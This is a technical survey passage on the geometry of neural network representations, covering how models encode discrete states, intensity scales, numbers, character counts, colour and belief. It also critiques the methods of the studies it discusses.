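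The study shows that noise and saturation can turn units with a continuous range into nearly binary ones when the task is discrete. The networks did not break up a continuous concept, because their tasks need only a few states, such as whether there is a digit to carry. A network that had to report a temperature would lose information if its units became nearly binary.

### Cutting up a torus

In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025), the inputs are continuous and only the answers are discrete. Each input has two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, which the network receives as

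x = [cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂].

The inputs therefore form a torus, which is a closed surface. Each angle counts as "on" between 0 and 180 degrees and "off" otherwise, and the network has to combine the two values using a logical rule. For example, AND gives 1 if both angles are on, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is.

To see what the hidden layers do with the torus, Brandon and colleagues compute the pullback metric. If z is the activation, the metric is the matrix

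G = [∂₁z · ∂₁z, ∂₁z · ∂₂z; ∂₂z · ∂₁z, ∂₂z · ∂₂z],

where ∂₁z is the rate at which the activation changes with θ₁, and the semicolon separates the rows. Small changes dθ₁ and dθ₂ move the activation by a squared distance of G₁₁dθ₁² + 2G₁₂dθ₁dθ₂ + G₂₂dθ₂². The metric thus measures distances in activation space and expresses them in the coordinates of the input, which is why it is called a pullback.

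For a single unit with one angle and the output tanh(3 sin θ), the metric is the squared rate of change of the output. That rate is 3 at the boundary θ = 0, about 0.12 at 45 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, the centre of the class. A one-degree step moves the activation about 25 times as far at the boundary as at 45 degrees. If the angles are evenly spread, about two thirds of the outputs lie beyond ±0.9. As in the earlier tanh example, the outputs are denser where the metric is smaller.

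Brandon and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with four hidden tanh units trained on XOR, and repeated the analysis for AND and OR, with inputs on a torus or a plane. Whatever the rule, the hidden layer stretched the input near the boundaries between on and off and compressed it elsewhere. The output layer stretched it only where the final answer changes. The networks therefore made each angle nearly binary before applying the logic. A network with only one hidden layer solved XOR about as well, but it had to do both steps at once and its metric was more complicated.

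Training also changed the topology. Whether an angle is on depends only on the sign of its sine, and in the networks trained on XOR the weights on the two cosines shrank almost to zero. To the extent that these weights vanish, θ and 180° − θ give the same activation, so each circle flattens into a segment and the torus, a closed surface, becomes a square patch with edges. Brandon and colleagues derive a stronger collapse for a purely linear network trained on AND. The network learns only sin θ₁ + sin θ₂, so the learned part of its activations reduces the torus to a line segment. It has no function like tanh to push values towards the two ends, so nothing in it becomes binary.

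Whether the torus folds depends on the size of the initial weights. Small weights lead to rich learning, in which the hidden layer changes to suit the task. Large weights lead to lazy learning, in which the hidden layer stays close to its random starting point and the network fits the answers using the features already there. With 100 hidden units, the rich networks ignored the cosines and found the same low-dimensional solution as the small networks, while the lazy networks kept a random, high-dimensional and mostly flat copy of the torus. Both learned the task, but when Brandon and colleagues left part of the torus out of the training data, only the rich networks gave correct answers there.

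Discrete answers alone don't force a network to break up its inputs, because the lazy networks gave such answers too. Noise doesn't always produce clusters either. When Brandon and colleagues added noise to the input angles, the stretching at the boundaries became weaker, the opposite of what Oliva and Lago-Fernández found. The results probably differ because the noise enters in different places. Saturated units can absorb noise inside a network, but noise on an angle near the boundary makes the correct answer itself uncertain, and a gradual change in the output represents the odds better than a jump.

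Brandon and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny and their inputs artificial, but researchers have known about similar clustering in large image classifiers since 2020.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, studied image classifiers that continue to train after they stop making errors on the training images. In the last layer before the output, all images of one class converge on a single point. The points for the K classes move to the corners of a regular simplex, where all pairs are equally far apart. The cosine between any two, measured from their common centre, is −1/(K − 1), which is −1/9 for ten classes. Unlike the simplices that Park and colleagues describe, this one requires equal spacing, so it would not arise from just any K points.

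Photographs vary continuously, so a gradual blend from a cat to a dog would still trace an unbroken path between two corners, but no training image lies on that path. The collapse describes how the data are distributed, as do the peaks in the tanh example.

Language models differ from these classifiers in several ways. Their classes are the possible next tokens, and some are far more common than others. The same text can continue in many ways, so there is often no single correct class. Training usually ends long before the model predicts its training text perfectly. A full regular simplex also doesn't fit, because K corners need K − 1 dimensions, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions.

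*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) found signs of neural collapse in hundreds of language models. These signs were stronger in larger models and with longer training, and they correlated with better predictions on new text, even among models of the same size. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), later theoretical work by Zhao and colleagues derives a similar geometry by treating the possible continuations as a soft label, a set of probabilities instead of one correct answer.

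For concept families, this kind of collapse need not produce one cluster per value, because it groups texts by what comes next. "It is 70" and "It is 71" are both likely to continue with "degrees", so complete collapse would bring their final activations together and erase the difference in temperature. The values would separate only where different words follow them. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes the semantic geometry of next-token prediction as transient, which is consistent with this account. Collapse also concerns the last layer, so we can infer little from it about the middle layers, where researchers have found most of the curves for years and numbers.

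### Does a model of 3D shapes use discrete positions?

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, conclude that Dora-VAE, a model that compresses a 3D object into a set of vectors and rebuilds the object from them, represents positions in space discretely. Clusters are less expected in such a model than in a classifier, because reconstruction requires exact values. They encoded 53,000 objects, each as 4,096 vectors of 64 numbers, with each vector belonging to one point on the object's surface.

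They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 directions, or features, about 8 of which were active for each vector. Most features responded in stripes, turning on for points within one or more bands along an axis and off elsewhere. In principle, three features, one for each axis, could have encoded a point's position.

To test whether the model uses these features, Miao and colleagues chose 16 per object, which gave 848,000 tests. They subtracted each feature in 5% increments and measured the error in the reconstructed object. The error typically hardly changed at first, rose quickly over a short interval and then levelled off. The rise was sharper for features that mattered more to the reconstruction. Parts of an object also vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across. When the researchers replaced one feature with another for the same axis, shapes moved to the second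 feature's region and largely kept their form.

These tests show convincingly that the features affect where the model places things. It is much less clear that the positions are discrete, because at least four other causes could produce the same pattern.

The first is the sparse autoencoder, which can use only about 8 features per vector and sets the rest to zero. It would therefore probably have to cover even a continuous line with a row of short, overlapping pieces, each of which would look like a stripe. The researchers' own checks suggest this too. They trained the autoencoder repeatedly on different parts of the data and compared the features it found. The average similarity between runs was 0.42 with 256 features and 0.21 with 1,024. They suspect that there are many ways to tile the same space. If the model had a fixed set of discrete states, different runs should agree on them more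 closely.

Dora-VAE's input could also cause the stripes. The model receives a positional encoding of each point's coordinates rather than the raw coordinates. Such encodings usually consist of sines and cosines at several frequencies, which repeat at regular intervals in space.

The model's output may also explain the shape of the error curves. Dora-VAE predicts whether each location is inside the object, and such a prediction saturates at yes or no. If the prediction is 1/(1 + exp(−s)) and removing a feature lowers s steadily from 5 to −5, the squared error reaches 0.6% of its final value when a quarter of the feature is gone, 25% at half and 87% at three quarters. The error therefore rises in a step like the one Miao and colleagues saw, even though s has no gap or preferred value. The activation plateaus in language models are a similar effect.

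Finally, subtracting a feature moves the vectors along a straight line. If the positions lie on a curve, that line leaves the curve and may skip the positions in between, as happened when Wurgaft and colleagues steered the weekdays in a straight line. Shapes can therefore vanish and reappear even if the representation is continuous.

Miao and colleagues do test for one artefact, which is whether the autoencoder biases where the step occurs for different features. They find that a feature's effect on the error predicts the step's position better than the feature's average strength or how often it is active. The test assumes that the steps exist, so it can't show whether the positions are discrete. As a possible cause, they propose that a feature's direction changes most in training for the inputs on which it is strongly active, so each feature might gradually specialise in one region. This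 is plausible, but they have not tested it, and specialised features could still overlap enough to cover the space without gaps.

A more direct test, without the autoencoder, would be to move a small shape along an axis in tiny steps, encode it at each step and track the vector for the same point on its surface. The vector would change steadily if the representation is continuous, but would barely change for many steps and then jump if the positions are discrete. Miao and colleagues report no such test, and they leave other models and other kinds of data to future work.

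## What happens at the ends of an intensity scale?

An intensity scale is a quantity that can be absent, weak or strong, such as heat, confidence, the strength of a sentiment, or the praise in "good", "great" and "superb". It can't be a loop, because the strongest value isn't next to the weakest. If a network placed "scorching" beside "barely warm", a small error in the activation could turn one into the other. (An intensity can accompany a loop, as the vividness of a colour accompanies its hue, but the vividness itself doesn't loop.)

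A continuous scale that contains its limit points has two ends, but many intensity scales may not contain them. Heat has no maximum that matters in ordinary text, and nobody can name the strongest possible praise. The simplest model of such a scale is a ray, which starts where the concept is absent and continues without limit, so it has one end and isn't compact. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes this model as the linear view, in which a concept is a direction in activation space and its intensity is the magnitude in that direction.

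### Where an end can come from

Some quantities have a limit of their own, as probabilities do at 0 and 1. A network can also produce something that looks like an end where the quantity continues, either because its representation crowds the stronger values together or because its arithmetic imposes a limit. These cases look different in activations:

| Cause | Equal steps towards the end | How to check |
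|---|---|---|
| The quantity has a limit | Can stay equal until the curve stops | No valid input lies beyond the end |
| The representation crowds values | Become gradually shorter | Stronger values extend the curve, but by less and less |
| ReLU | Vanish at a threshold | Values differ before the operation and coincide after it |
| Normalisation | Turn the activation by ever smaller angles | The length keeps growing while the direction settles |
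| Softmax | Change the probabilities less and less | The scores before the softmax keep moving apart |

On a logarithmic scale, neighbouring numbers get closer together as they increase, but the curve has no upper end because every tenfold increase covers the same distance. If each tenfold increase instead covered half the distance of the one before, the curve would saturate, approaching a limit, and all the remaining numbers would fit into a stretch as long as the last step. A logarithmic scale has no lower end either, because each halving moves the activation by the same amount, which puts zero infinitely far away. A network that also represents the complete absence of heat therefore has to deviate from the logarithmic scale near zero.

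A ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, returns its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. If a ReLU unit's input is the temperature minus 30, its output is 5 at 35 degrees but 0 at both 10 and 20. Later layers can't distinguish 10 from 20 using this unit alone, although other units may still carry the difference.

Most language models normalise an activation, rescaling it to a standard length, before each block uses it. Suppose that more heat adds more of a vector v to an activation a, and that v is perpendicular to a. When the added part is as long as a, the direction has turned by 45 degrees. At two, four and eight times that length, it has turned by 63, 76 and 83 degrees, and it never reaches 90. The activation can grow without limit, but as heat increases further, the direction the blocks receive hardly changes.

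### How softmax bounds an endless scale

The softmax converts a network's output scores, or logits, into probabilities. With two options whose logits differ by z, the probability of the favoured one is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Researchers often compare distributions by the square roots of their probabilities. Because p and 1 − p add to 1, the point (√(1 − p), √p) lies on a quarter circle, at the angle arctan(exp(z/2)).

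| Logit difference z | Probability p | Angle | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 45.0° | |
| 4 | 0.982 | 82.3° | 37.3° |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 89.0° | 6.7° |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 89.9° | 0.9° |

The second step of 4 covers less than a fifth of the angle covered by the first, and each later step covers about a seventh of the angle covered by the one before it. If z can be any real number, the angles fill the open arc between 0 and 90 degrees. The arc is bounded but excludes both endpoints, so it isn't compact and has no boundary points. In practice, rounding adds the missing endpoints, as it does for tanh, and p becomes exactly 1 when z reaches about 17.

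In a plot of a model's output probabilities, confidence can seem to reach a maximum while the logits are still moving apart. Someone who finds crowding at the confident end should check the logits before drawing conclusions about the representation.

### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line already contains. This count isn't an intensity in the everyday sense, but it has the same structure, starting at a lowest value and increasing from there.

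The researchers wrapped prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form a twisting curve in those six dimensions, which looks like a helix in the first three. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit doesn't show that a scale is straight.

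The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and, within the six dimensions only, replaced the average activation for that count with the average for a different count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Normalisation is one proposed reason for the bending. Placing 150 distinguishable counts along a straight line would require activations of very different lengths. After normalisation, even an endless straight line spans at most 180 degrees, so neighbouring counts would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep its points at similar distances from the origin and still separate them well.

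The curve starts at 1 because a count can't be lower, and ends at 150 because the data has no wider lines. Feature dictionaries of different sizes (from a method closely related to sparse autoencoders) divided the counts into very similar ranges, which led Gurnee and colleagues to suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor for the representation. Their simulation of the curve's ripples doesn't test this hypothesis, because it joins the ends into a circle to avoid boundary effects and so can't predict what happens near an end.

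Resolution seems to fall as the character count grows. Ten features cover the scale, usually with two active at a time, and the later ones respond to wider ranges of counts. Probes trained to recognise individual counts show the same widening. Their typical error is 5 characters, but this figure pools all the counts, so it doesn't show how much worse the probes get at higher counts.

The widening may come partly from the data, because the probes and averages for high counts are based on fewer examples. A count of 140 can occur only in lines at least 140 characters wide, which are 3 of the 28 widths, while a count of 10 occurs at every width.

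The same model represents the number of characters remaining in the line on a scale without obvious crowding. Three attention heads each respond most strongly to a different part of this range, and the sum of their outputs is an evenly spaced curve. However, this scale is short, and nearly every line, whatever its width, passes through the lowest values. The contrast with the character count could come from the needs of the task or from how often each value occurs.

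T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated part of the work on openly available models and also found features whose response rises and then falls as position increases, so this way of covering a scale is not unique to Claude.

### Do large numbers crowd together?

Numbers allow a better test of crowding because they span many orders of magnitude. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentence templates and averaged each number's activations across the templates. The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The distance between two numbers' activations should depend on the difference between the numbers if the spacing is even, and on the difference between their logarithms if the spacing is logarithmic.

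Logarithmic spacing fit the distances best in all 16 of the layers that Cacioli had chosen in advance, in both models. At Llama's best layers, it explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, against 14 to 32% for even spacing. It also fit better than even spacing for durations from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. A more flexible formula, in which position is a power of the number, gave an exponent of about 0.01 for numbers. An exponent of 1 would mean even spacing, and one close to 0 gives nearly logarithmic spacing. So up to 1,000, larger numbers sit closer together, but their positions don't approach a limit.

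Cacioli also tested whether precision falls as numbers grow, and got mixed results. The test isn't very informative, because it compares neighbouring numbers in a list where the gaps between neighbours grow from 1 to 300.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) grouped numbers around successive powers of ten. They gave models prompts containing a few examples of a number copied across an equals sign, followed by a new number and an equals sign, and recorded the activation at the last token. They then projected the activations onto one principal component, measured the gaps between the averages of successive groups, and fitted the gaps with αβⁱ, where i counts the powers of ten.

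The index β distinguishes crowding from saturation. Even spacing gives β = 10, because each gap between powers of ten is ten times as long as the last, and logarithmic spacing gives β = 1. When β is below 1, the gaps shrink and the curve approaches a limit. The order correlation in the table measures how well positions on the component follow the order of the values.

| Model | Numbers: β | Numbers: order correlation | Letter strings: β | Letter strings: order correlation |
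|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Three of the models appear to saturate. In Pythia, all the numbers beyond the largest group would fit into a stretch only 1.2 times as long as the last gap. But the index may partly measure how long the written number is. AlQuabeh and colleagues made random letter strings with as many tokens as the numbers, and in Pythia these strings produced almost the same index and a similar order.

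Projecting onto one component can also make a scale look saturated, because the horseshoe effect flattens the first principal component near the ends of a line. In these models, the first component captured only 31 to 60% of the variance, leaving much of the arrangement in other directions. Cacioli's distances don't have this problem because they use the full activation space.

Supervised projections have the opposite bias. When AlQuabeh and colleagues looked for the direction that best predicted the number, β exceeded 1 in all six models. A probe fitted to evenly spaced labels will stretch a crowded scale wherever possible. There is therefore fairly good evidence for logarithmic crowding but only weak evidence for saturation.

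Crowding in the activations may also have little effect on the output. Cacioli pushed Llama's activations along a direction fitted to the logarithm of the number while the model compared two quantities. At layer 5, this changed the model's choice about four times as much as pushing in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had hardly more effect than random pushes. The model may still use the later representation in a way that pushing along one straight direction doesn't detect.

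### Words that express degrees

Language also expresses intensity without numbers. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a temperature curve with separate sparse-autoencoder features at its cold and hot ends. Another Goodfire curve orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire".

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 distinguishes ten degree words, from "slightly" to "drastically". The model had to set the percentage of working time a team spends on innovation. When the model was not told the current percentage, the ten words produced only five different median settings. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" both gave 70%.

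The differences between the words disappeared near the top of the scale. When the current setting in the prompt was close to zero, the stronger words led to settings about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker words did. When it was 75%, all ten words led to a median setting of 80%. At 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs, typically because the percentages for all tasks had to add up to 100.

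In this experiment the quantity has a limit, and the outputs crowd together as they approach it. The activations for the ten words may not crowd together, since the model could represent the words differently and still output similar values when only a small increase is possible. Repeating the task with a quantity that has no upper limit, such as a budget, would show whether the crowding comes from the activations or from the limit.

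Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied 121 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "some" and "all" or "warm" and "hot". People usually take "some" to imply "not all", but they rarely take "warm" to imply "not hot". Cho recorded activations for three versions of a sentence, one with the weaker word, one with the stronger word, and one with both "not" and the stronger word. The first version counted as having the implied meaning if its activation was more similar to the third version's than to the second's.

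Adding the same vector at the same strength to every sentence increased the implied meaning in all four models that Cho tested, but it erased the differences between word pairs. The rank correlation with the original order was between −0.02 and 0.05, which shows that a uniform shift can flatten a graded scale. When each of the five grades of word pairs had its own strength, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.39. Cho concludes that the activations encode graded sensitivity, but this is weak evidence because the choice of strengths itself introduces differences between the pairs. The method also compares shifted activations without passing them through the rest of the network, so it doesn't measure effects on the output.

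### Steering beyond the natural range

Steering can make a concept stronger than any input would, and the result is usually bad text. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses from Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence test at steering strength 1. Only 63 passed at strength 3, and only 4 at strength 5.

The activations themselves do not reach a limit. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniform steering moved the activations of Qwen3.6-27B further and further as the strength increased, while the quality of the text fell. Normalisation may explain the drop in quality. When the added vector is eight times as long as the rest of the activation, normalisation shrinks the rest to about an eighth of its former size, so the later layers receive a very strong signal for the concept and little information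 about the sentence.

Other results fit this explanation. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered models often stopped addressing the user's request, and they averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for models that received an instruction in the prompt. For personality traits, steering and prompting produced similarly strong effects. A strong trait therefore doesn't have to make the text incoherent, and the incoherence probably comes from how steering produces the trait.

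*Steering at the Source* (2026) tested six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when steering exaggerated a persona than when it suppressed one, although excessive suppression also damaged the text. This difference would make sense if ordinary activations lie closer to the neutral end of the scale, but the strength of the effect could also depend on the vectors themselves.

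Steering can cause a loss of coherence without passing the end of a scale, because a straight push can leave a curved scale partway along. Goodfire trained a small network to predict images of a car in a valley, and the activations for the car's positions formed a curve like a piece of string. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly. Steering in a straight line between two ordinary positions garbled the image, and sometimes the car jumped to a third position.

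Changing the length of the activation may cause part of the damage. *Angular Steering* (2025) keeps the length fixed by rotating the activation within a plane instead of adding a vector. Scores on standard tests mostly held up around the whole circle, except in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which did worse between 160 and 280 degrees. The circle comes from the method, since a full rotation returns any activation to its starting point, and it doesn't show that the behaviour itself forms a loop.

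Researchers are beginning to study systematically how strongly a model can be steered before its output degrades. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses the trade-off between the desired effect and the distortion of next-token predictions in a simplified transformer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) searches for the greatest steering strength at which a second model still judges the text coherent, and finds that it is generally lower in smaller models. To relate this strength to an intensity scale, one would also need to measure how far activations from natural inputs extend in the same direction. If the text becomes incoherent well before or well beyond the strongest natural value, that point doesn't mark the end of the scale.

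### Could the end come from the prompts or from rare values?

As with the years, researchers can extend the range to find out whether an end comes from their choice of inputs. For the character counts, they could test lines of 200 and 300 characters to see whether the curve continues. If the activations for those lines were nearly the same as the one for 150 characters, the representation itself would saturate.

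Extreme values are often rare in text, so a network may have too few chances to learn to represent them well. Rarity could also produce the logarithmic spacing of numbers. Suppose a network gives each number an amount of space proportional to its frequency. If frequency falls as 1/n, so does the spacing near n, and adding up the spacings puts n at a position that grows roughly as log n.

Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web pages and found that frequency falls roughly as n to the power of −0.77. In this simplest version of the theory, position would grow as n to the power of 0.23, which is less crowded than the logarithmic spacing in the models. As a control, Cacioli used 26 nouns about as frequent as the numbers. Their arrangement followed meaning much more closely than frequency, so rarity alone doesn't place words along a scale. It could still determine the spacing along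 a scale that meaning creates.

The spacing between values may depend on how common they are in the training text. In GPT-2 small, recent years lay further apart than earlier ones, which would make sense if recent years are more common in that text. If large values always crowded together, recent years would have been closer together than earlier ones.

Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests another explanation. Their measure of co-occurrence adjusts for how common each word is. If 10 appears near 20 as often, relative to chance, as 100 appears near 200, the theory predicts even spacing on a logarithmic scale, however rare the larger numbers are.

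To decide between the explanations, researchers could train a small model on each of three artificial texts that differ only in how often each value occurs. Weak values would be more common in the first text, strong values in the second, and all values equally common in the third. The researchers should measure equally many examples of each value and compare the distance between neighbouring values with the scatter around them, since closer values are just as easy to distinguish if they also scatter less. If the crowding moves to whichever values are rare, frequency causes it. If it stays at the strong end in all three models, the cause is the relationships between the values or the network's arithmetic, and comparing activations before and after each operation would show which.

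## What if a family loops in one direction and ends in another?

Hue goes round a loop, while the vividness of a colour runs along a scale that stops. A family with both kinds of coordinate has an edge wherever the scale stops, and the loop does nothing to remove it. If A and B are two families, A × B is the set of all pairs of their values, and ∂ stands for the boundary, then

∂(A × B) = (∂A × B) ∪ (A × ∂B).

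A pair of values is on the edge of the combined family if either value is at an end of its own family. If both families are compact, their combination is closed only if neither has an end.

The formula assumes that different pairs are different points, which is not always true. On a globe, longitude loops and latitude stops at the poles, but every longitude at a pole gives the same point. The circle of longitudes shrinks to that point, so the globe has no edge there. When a family combines a loop with a scale, its shape depends on whether the loop shrinks to a point at the ends of the scale.

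| Coordinates | Shape | Edge | Closed surface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two loops | Torus | None | Yes |
| Two scales | Rectangle | One rim with four corners | No |
| Loop and scale, loop survives at both ends | Cylinder wall | Two circles | No |
| Loop and scale, loop shrinks away at one end | Disc | One circle | No |
| Loop and scale, loop shrinks away at both ends | Sphere | None | Yes |

### Colour is a solid

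A colour has three coordinates. Hue is its position on the colour wheel, lightness runs from black to white, and colourfulness measures how far the colour is from the grey of the same lightness. Grey has no hue, so the colours at each lightness form a disc with grey in the centre and the most vivid colours around the rim. The discs shrink to a point towards black and white, because neither pure black nor pure white can be vivid. The stacked discs form a solid that one could stretch into a ball.

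The surface of this solid is closed, but it contains only black, white and the most vivid colours of each hue and lightness. On a computer screen, which mixes red, green and blue light at levels from 0 to 255, a colour is on the surface only if at least one of its levels is 0 or 255. This is true of 2.3% of the 16.8 million combinations, so a closed-surface model of colour would leave out the rest. The standard web colours navy and orange are on the surface, while beige, chocolate and mid-grey are inside.

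Modell suggests two models of the whole family, a cylinder (a circle of hues combined with a plane for the other two coordinates) and a cube (three straight axes). The straight axes have no ends as he writes them, so neither model has an edge or is compact. Limiting both to real colours gives them edges, but they differ at grey. In the cylinder, a grey with a red hue and a grey with a green hue are different points, so a tunnel runs through the solid and its surface is a torus. In the cube, the greys form a single line from black to white, so there is no tunnel and the surface can be bent into a sphere. The cube is correct about grey, while the cylinder works only for colours vivid enough to have a definite hue.

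The best-known loop of colours in this literature doesn't show whether colours form a ring or a filled disc. Modell and colleagues took text embeddings, vectors that represent a whole text, from an OpenAI model for sentences such as "The color of the object is …". The colour names fell roughly on a loop in the order of the colour wheel. But the researchers had first removed names for colours with low saturation or high brightness, names that did not obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers. With the greys removed, the remaining colours would form a ring even if grey belonged in the middle. The loop is decent evidence that hue is cyclic in these embeddings. To learn about the rest of the colour solid, one would put the greys back and see whether they fall inside the loop.

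*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compares activations with the whole colour solid in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which equal distances look like roughly equal differences to people. For every pair of colours, the paper computes the similarity exp(−d²/2σ²) twice, once with d as the distance in CIELAB and once with d as the distance between activations. It then scores how well the two tables of similarities agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

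In six models, the agreement scores ranged from about 0 to 0.2. They were highest in the early to middle layers and fell towards the output. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) describes the geometry of perceptual domains as similarly short-lived. Yet information about colour was present, since linear probes classified colours with 96.7% accuracy at the layers where the agreement scores peaked.

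The low scores are weaker evidence against a colour solid than they appear. Loyola and colleagues averaged activations over all the words in each description, and many descriptions came from a website where people invent names such as "garden's darkest night" or "petite amie" (girlfriend). The activations for those names must encode much besides colour. Also, a clean loop or disc that occupied only a few of the thousands of dimensions would contribute little to distances measured across all of them. The scores are evidence that perceived colour doesn't dominate these activations, but they don't settle the topology of the colour representation.

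Models that process images allow a better test, because a researcher can paint any shade without naming it. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of six colours from pictures of coloured shapes. When they replaced an activation's component along "red" with an equal component along "blue", one model, Qwen2.5-VL, described a red rose as blue, so the vectors affect what the model reports. But every swap ended at one of the six named colours, so the experiment gives evidence about only those six points on the colour wheel. The weekday swaps were limited in the same way.

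Savietto and colleagues also found that nearby hues have similar vectors and that shades within one colour category are compressed together, so the representation of colour may be partway from a continuum to clusters. An obvious next experiment is to show the model patches of every hue that fade step by step to grey. The activations form a disc if their loop shrinks to a point as the patches fade, and the wall of a cylinder if the loop stays the same size.

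### Emotions that fade to neutral

The circumplex model of emotion in psychology has the same structure as a disc of colours. It arranges kinds of emotion around a circle, with joy roughly opposite sadness, and treats strength as distance from a neutral centre. Irritation and contentment are quite different, but both fade into the same neutral state. The family isn't a closed surface, whether or not emotions have a maximum strength. If they do, the disc has a rim. If they can always be stronger, the family is an endless plane, which has no edge but isn't compact.

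Modell mentions another model, with separate scales for valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal (how agitated) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). Because each of the three scales has two ends, the possible states fill a box. Like the colour solid, the box has a closed surface, and every state on that surface is extreme on at least one scale.

Testing these models on a language model has the same problem as the loop of colour names. Suppose someone averages the activations for strong joy, fear, anger and sadness and finds a ring. The family could still be a disc, because none of the prompts was neutral or nearly so. A better test would compare emotions at different strengths. If the family is a disc, the activations for faint anger and faint joy should be closer together than those for fury and elation.

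If emotions lie on a circle around neutral, opposite emotions should have opposite vectors. The forum post about Park and colleagues' work reports nearly perpendicular vectors for joy and sadness, but this is only weak evidence against such a circle, because the method produces right angles even from random vectors.

### Belief has its edge at certainty

A belief about which of n outcomes will happen is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. These lists fill a simplex of n − 1 dimensions, which is a segment for two outcomes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A belief that rules out an outcome lies on a face of the simplex, and certainty about one outcome is a corner, so the family's boundary contains its most informative members. The four faces of a tetrahedron form a closed surface, but it contains only beliefs that rule out at least one outcome.

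Wurgaft and colleagues excluded the simplex's faces to obtain a smooth manifold. The more serious obstacle is where faces meet, because the simplex looks like a wedge there, and a smooth manifold can't have wedges even at its boundary. Near the middle of a face, the simplex looks like half of a flat space, which a manifold with boundary allows. Excluding the faces removes the boundary only by definition, since beliefs can still get as close to certainty as the network's precision allows.

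Wurgaft and colleagues use the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates, which puts beliefs about two outcomes on a quarter circle and beliefs about more outcomes on a sphere. The sphere is a closed manifold, but the family of distributions is not, because square roots are never negative and the distributions therefore cover only part of the sphere. With three outcomes, they cover an eighth of it, a curved triangle whose edges are the family's boundary. The weekday experiment had eight outcomes, the seven days and "other", so the distributions cover 1/256 of a seven-dimensional sphere.

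Square roots also distort distances near the faces, because the slope of √p, which is 1/(2√p), grows without limit as p approaches zero. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.0001 moves the point about as far as raising it from 0.25 to 0.26.

The beliefs that arise may fill only part of the simplex. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols can work out a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol. Suppose there are three states and three symbols, each symbol sends the whole triangle of beliefs into a smaller triangle inside it, and the three smaller triangles don't overlap. After one symbol the belief must lie in one of 3 small triangles, after two in one of 9, and after ten in one of 59,049. In the limit, the possible beliefs form a fractal with gaps at every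 scale.

Modell and colleagues cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who found such fractal geometry in networks trained on simulated hidden Markov models. The fractal is neither a closed surface nor a surface with an edge, even though the simplex around it is a triangle. The result comes from artificial processes with known states, so it shows that training can produce this geometry but doesn't show what beliefs about ordinary text look like.

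In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs with continuous values in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The activations for μ from 300 to 700, with σ fixed at 100, formed a smooth curve. Those for σ from 20 to 200, with μ fixed at 500, formed another curve at right angles to it.

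Neither the mean nor σ loops. The mean lies on a line, and σ starts at zero, where all the probability falls on one number and the belief reaches a corner of the simplex. The limits of 300 and 700 for the mean and 20 and 200 for σ are only the range the researchers chose. Within that range, the evidence for a continuum is stronger than it is for the weekdays, because Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe for each of several means and could construct the probe for 350 by interpolating from its neighbours.

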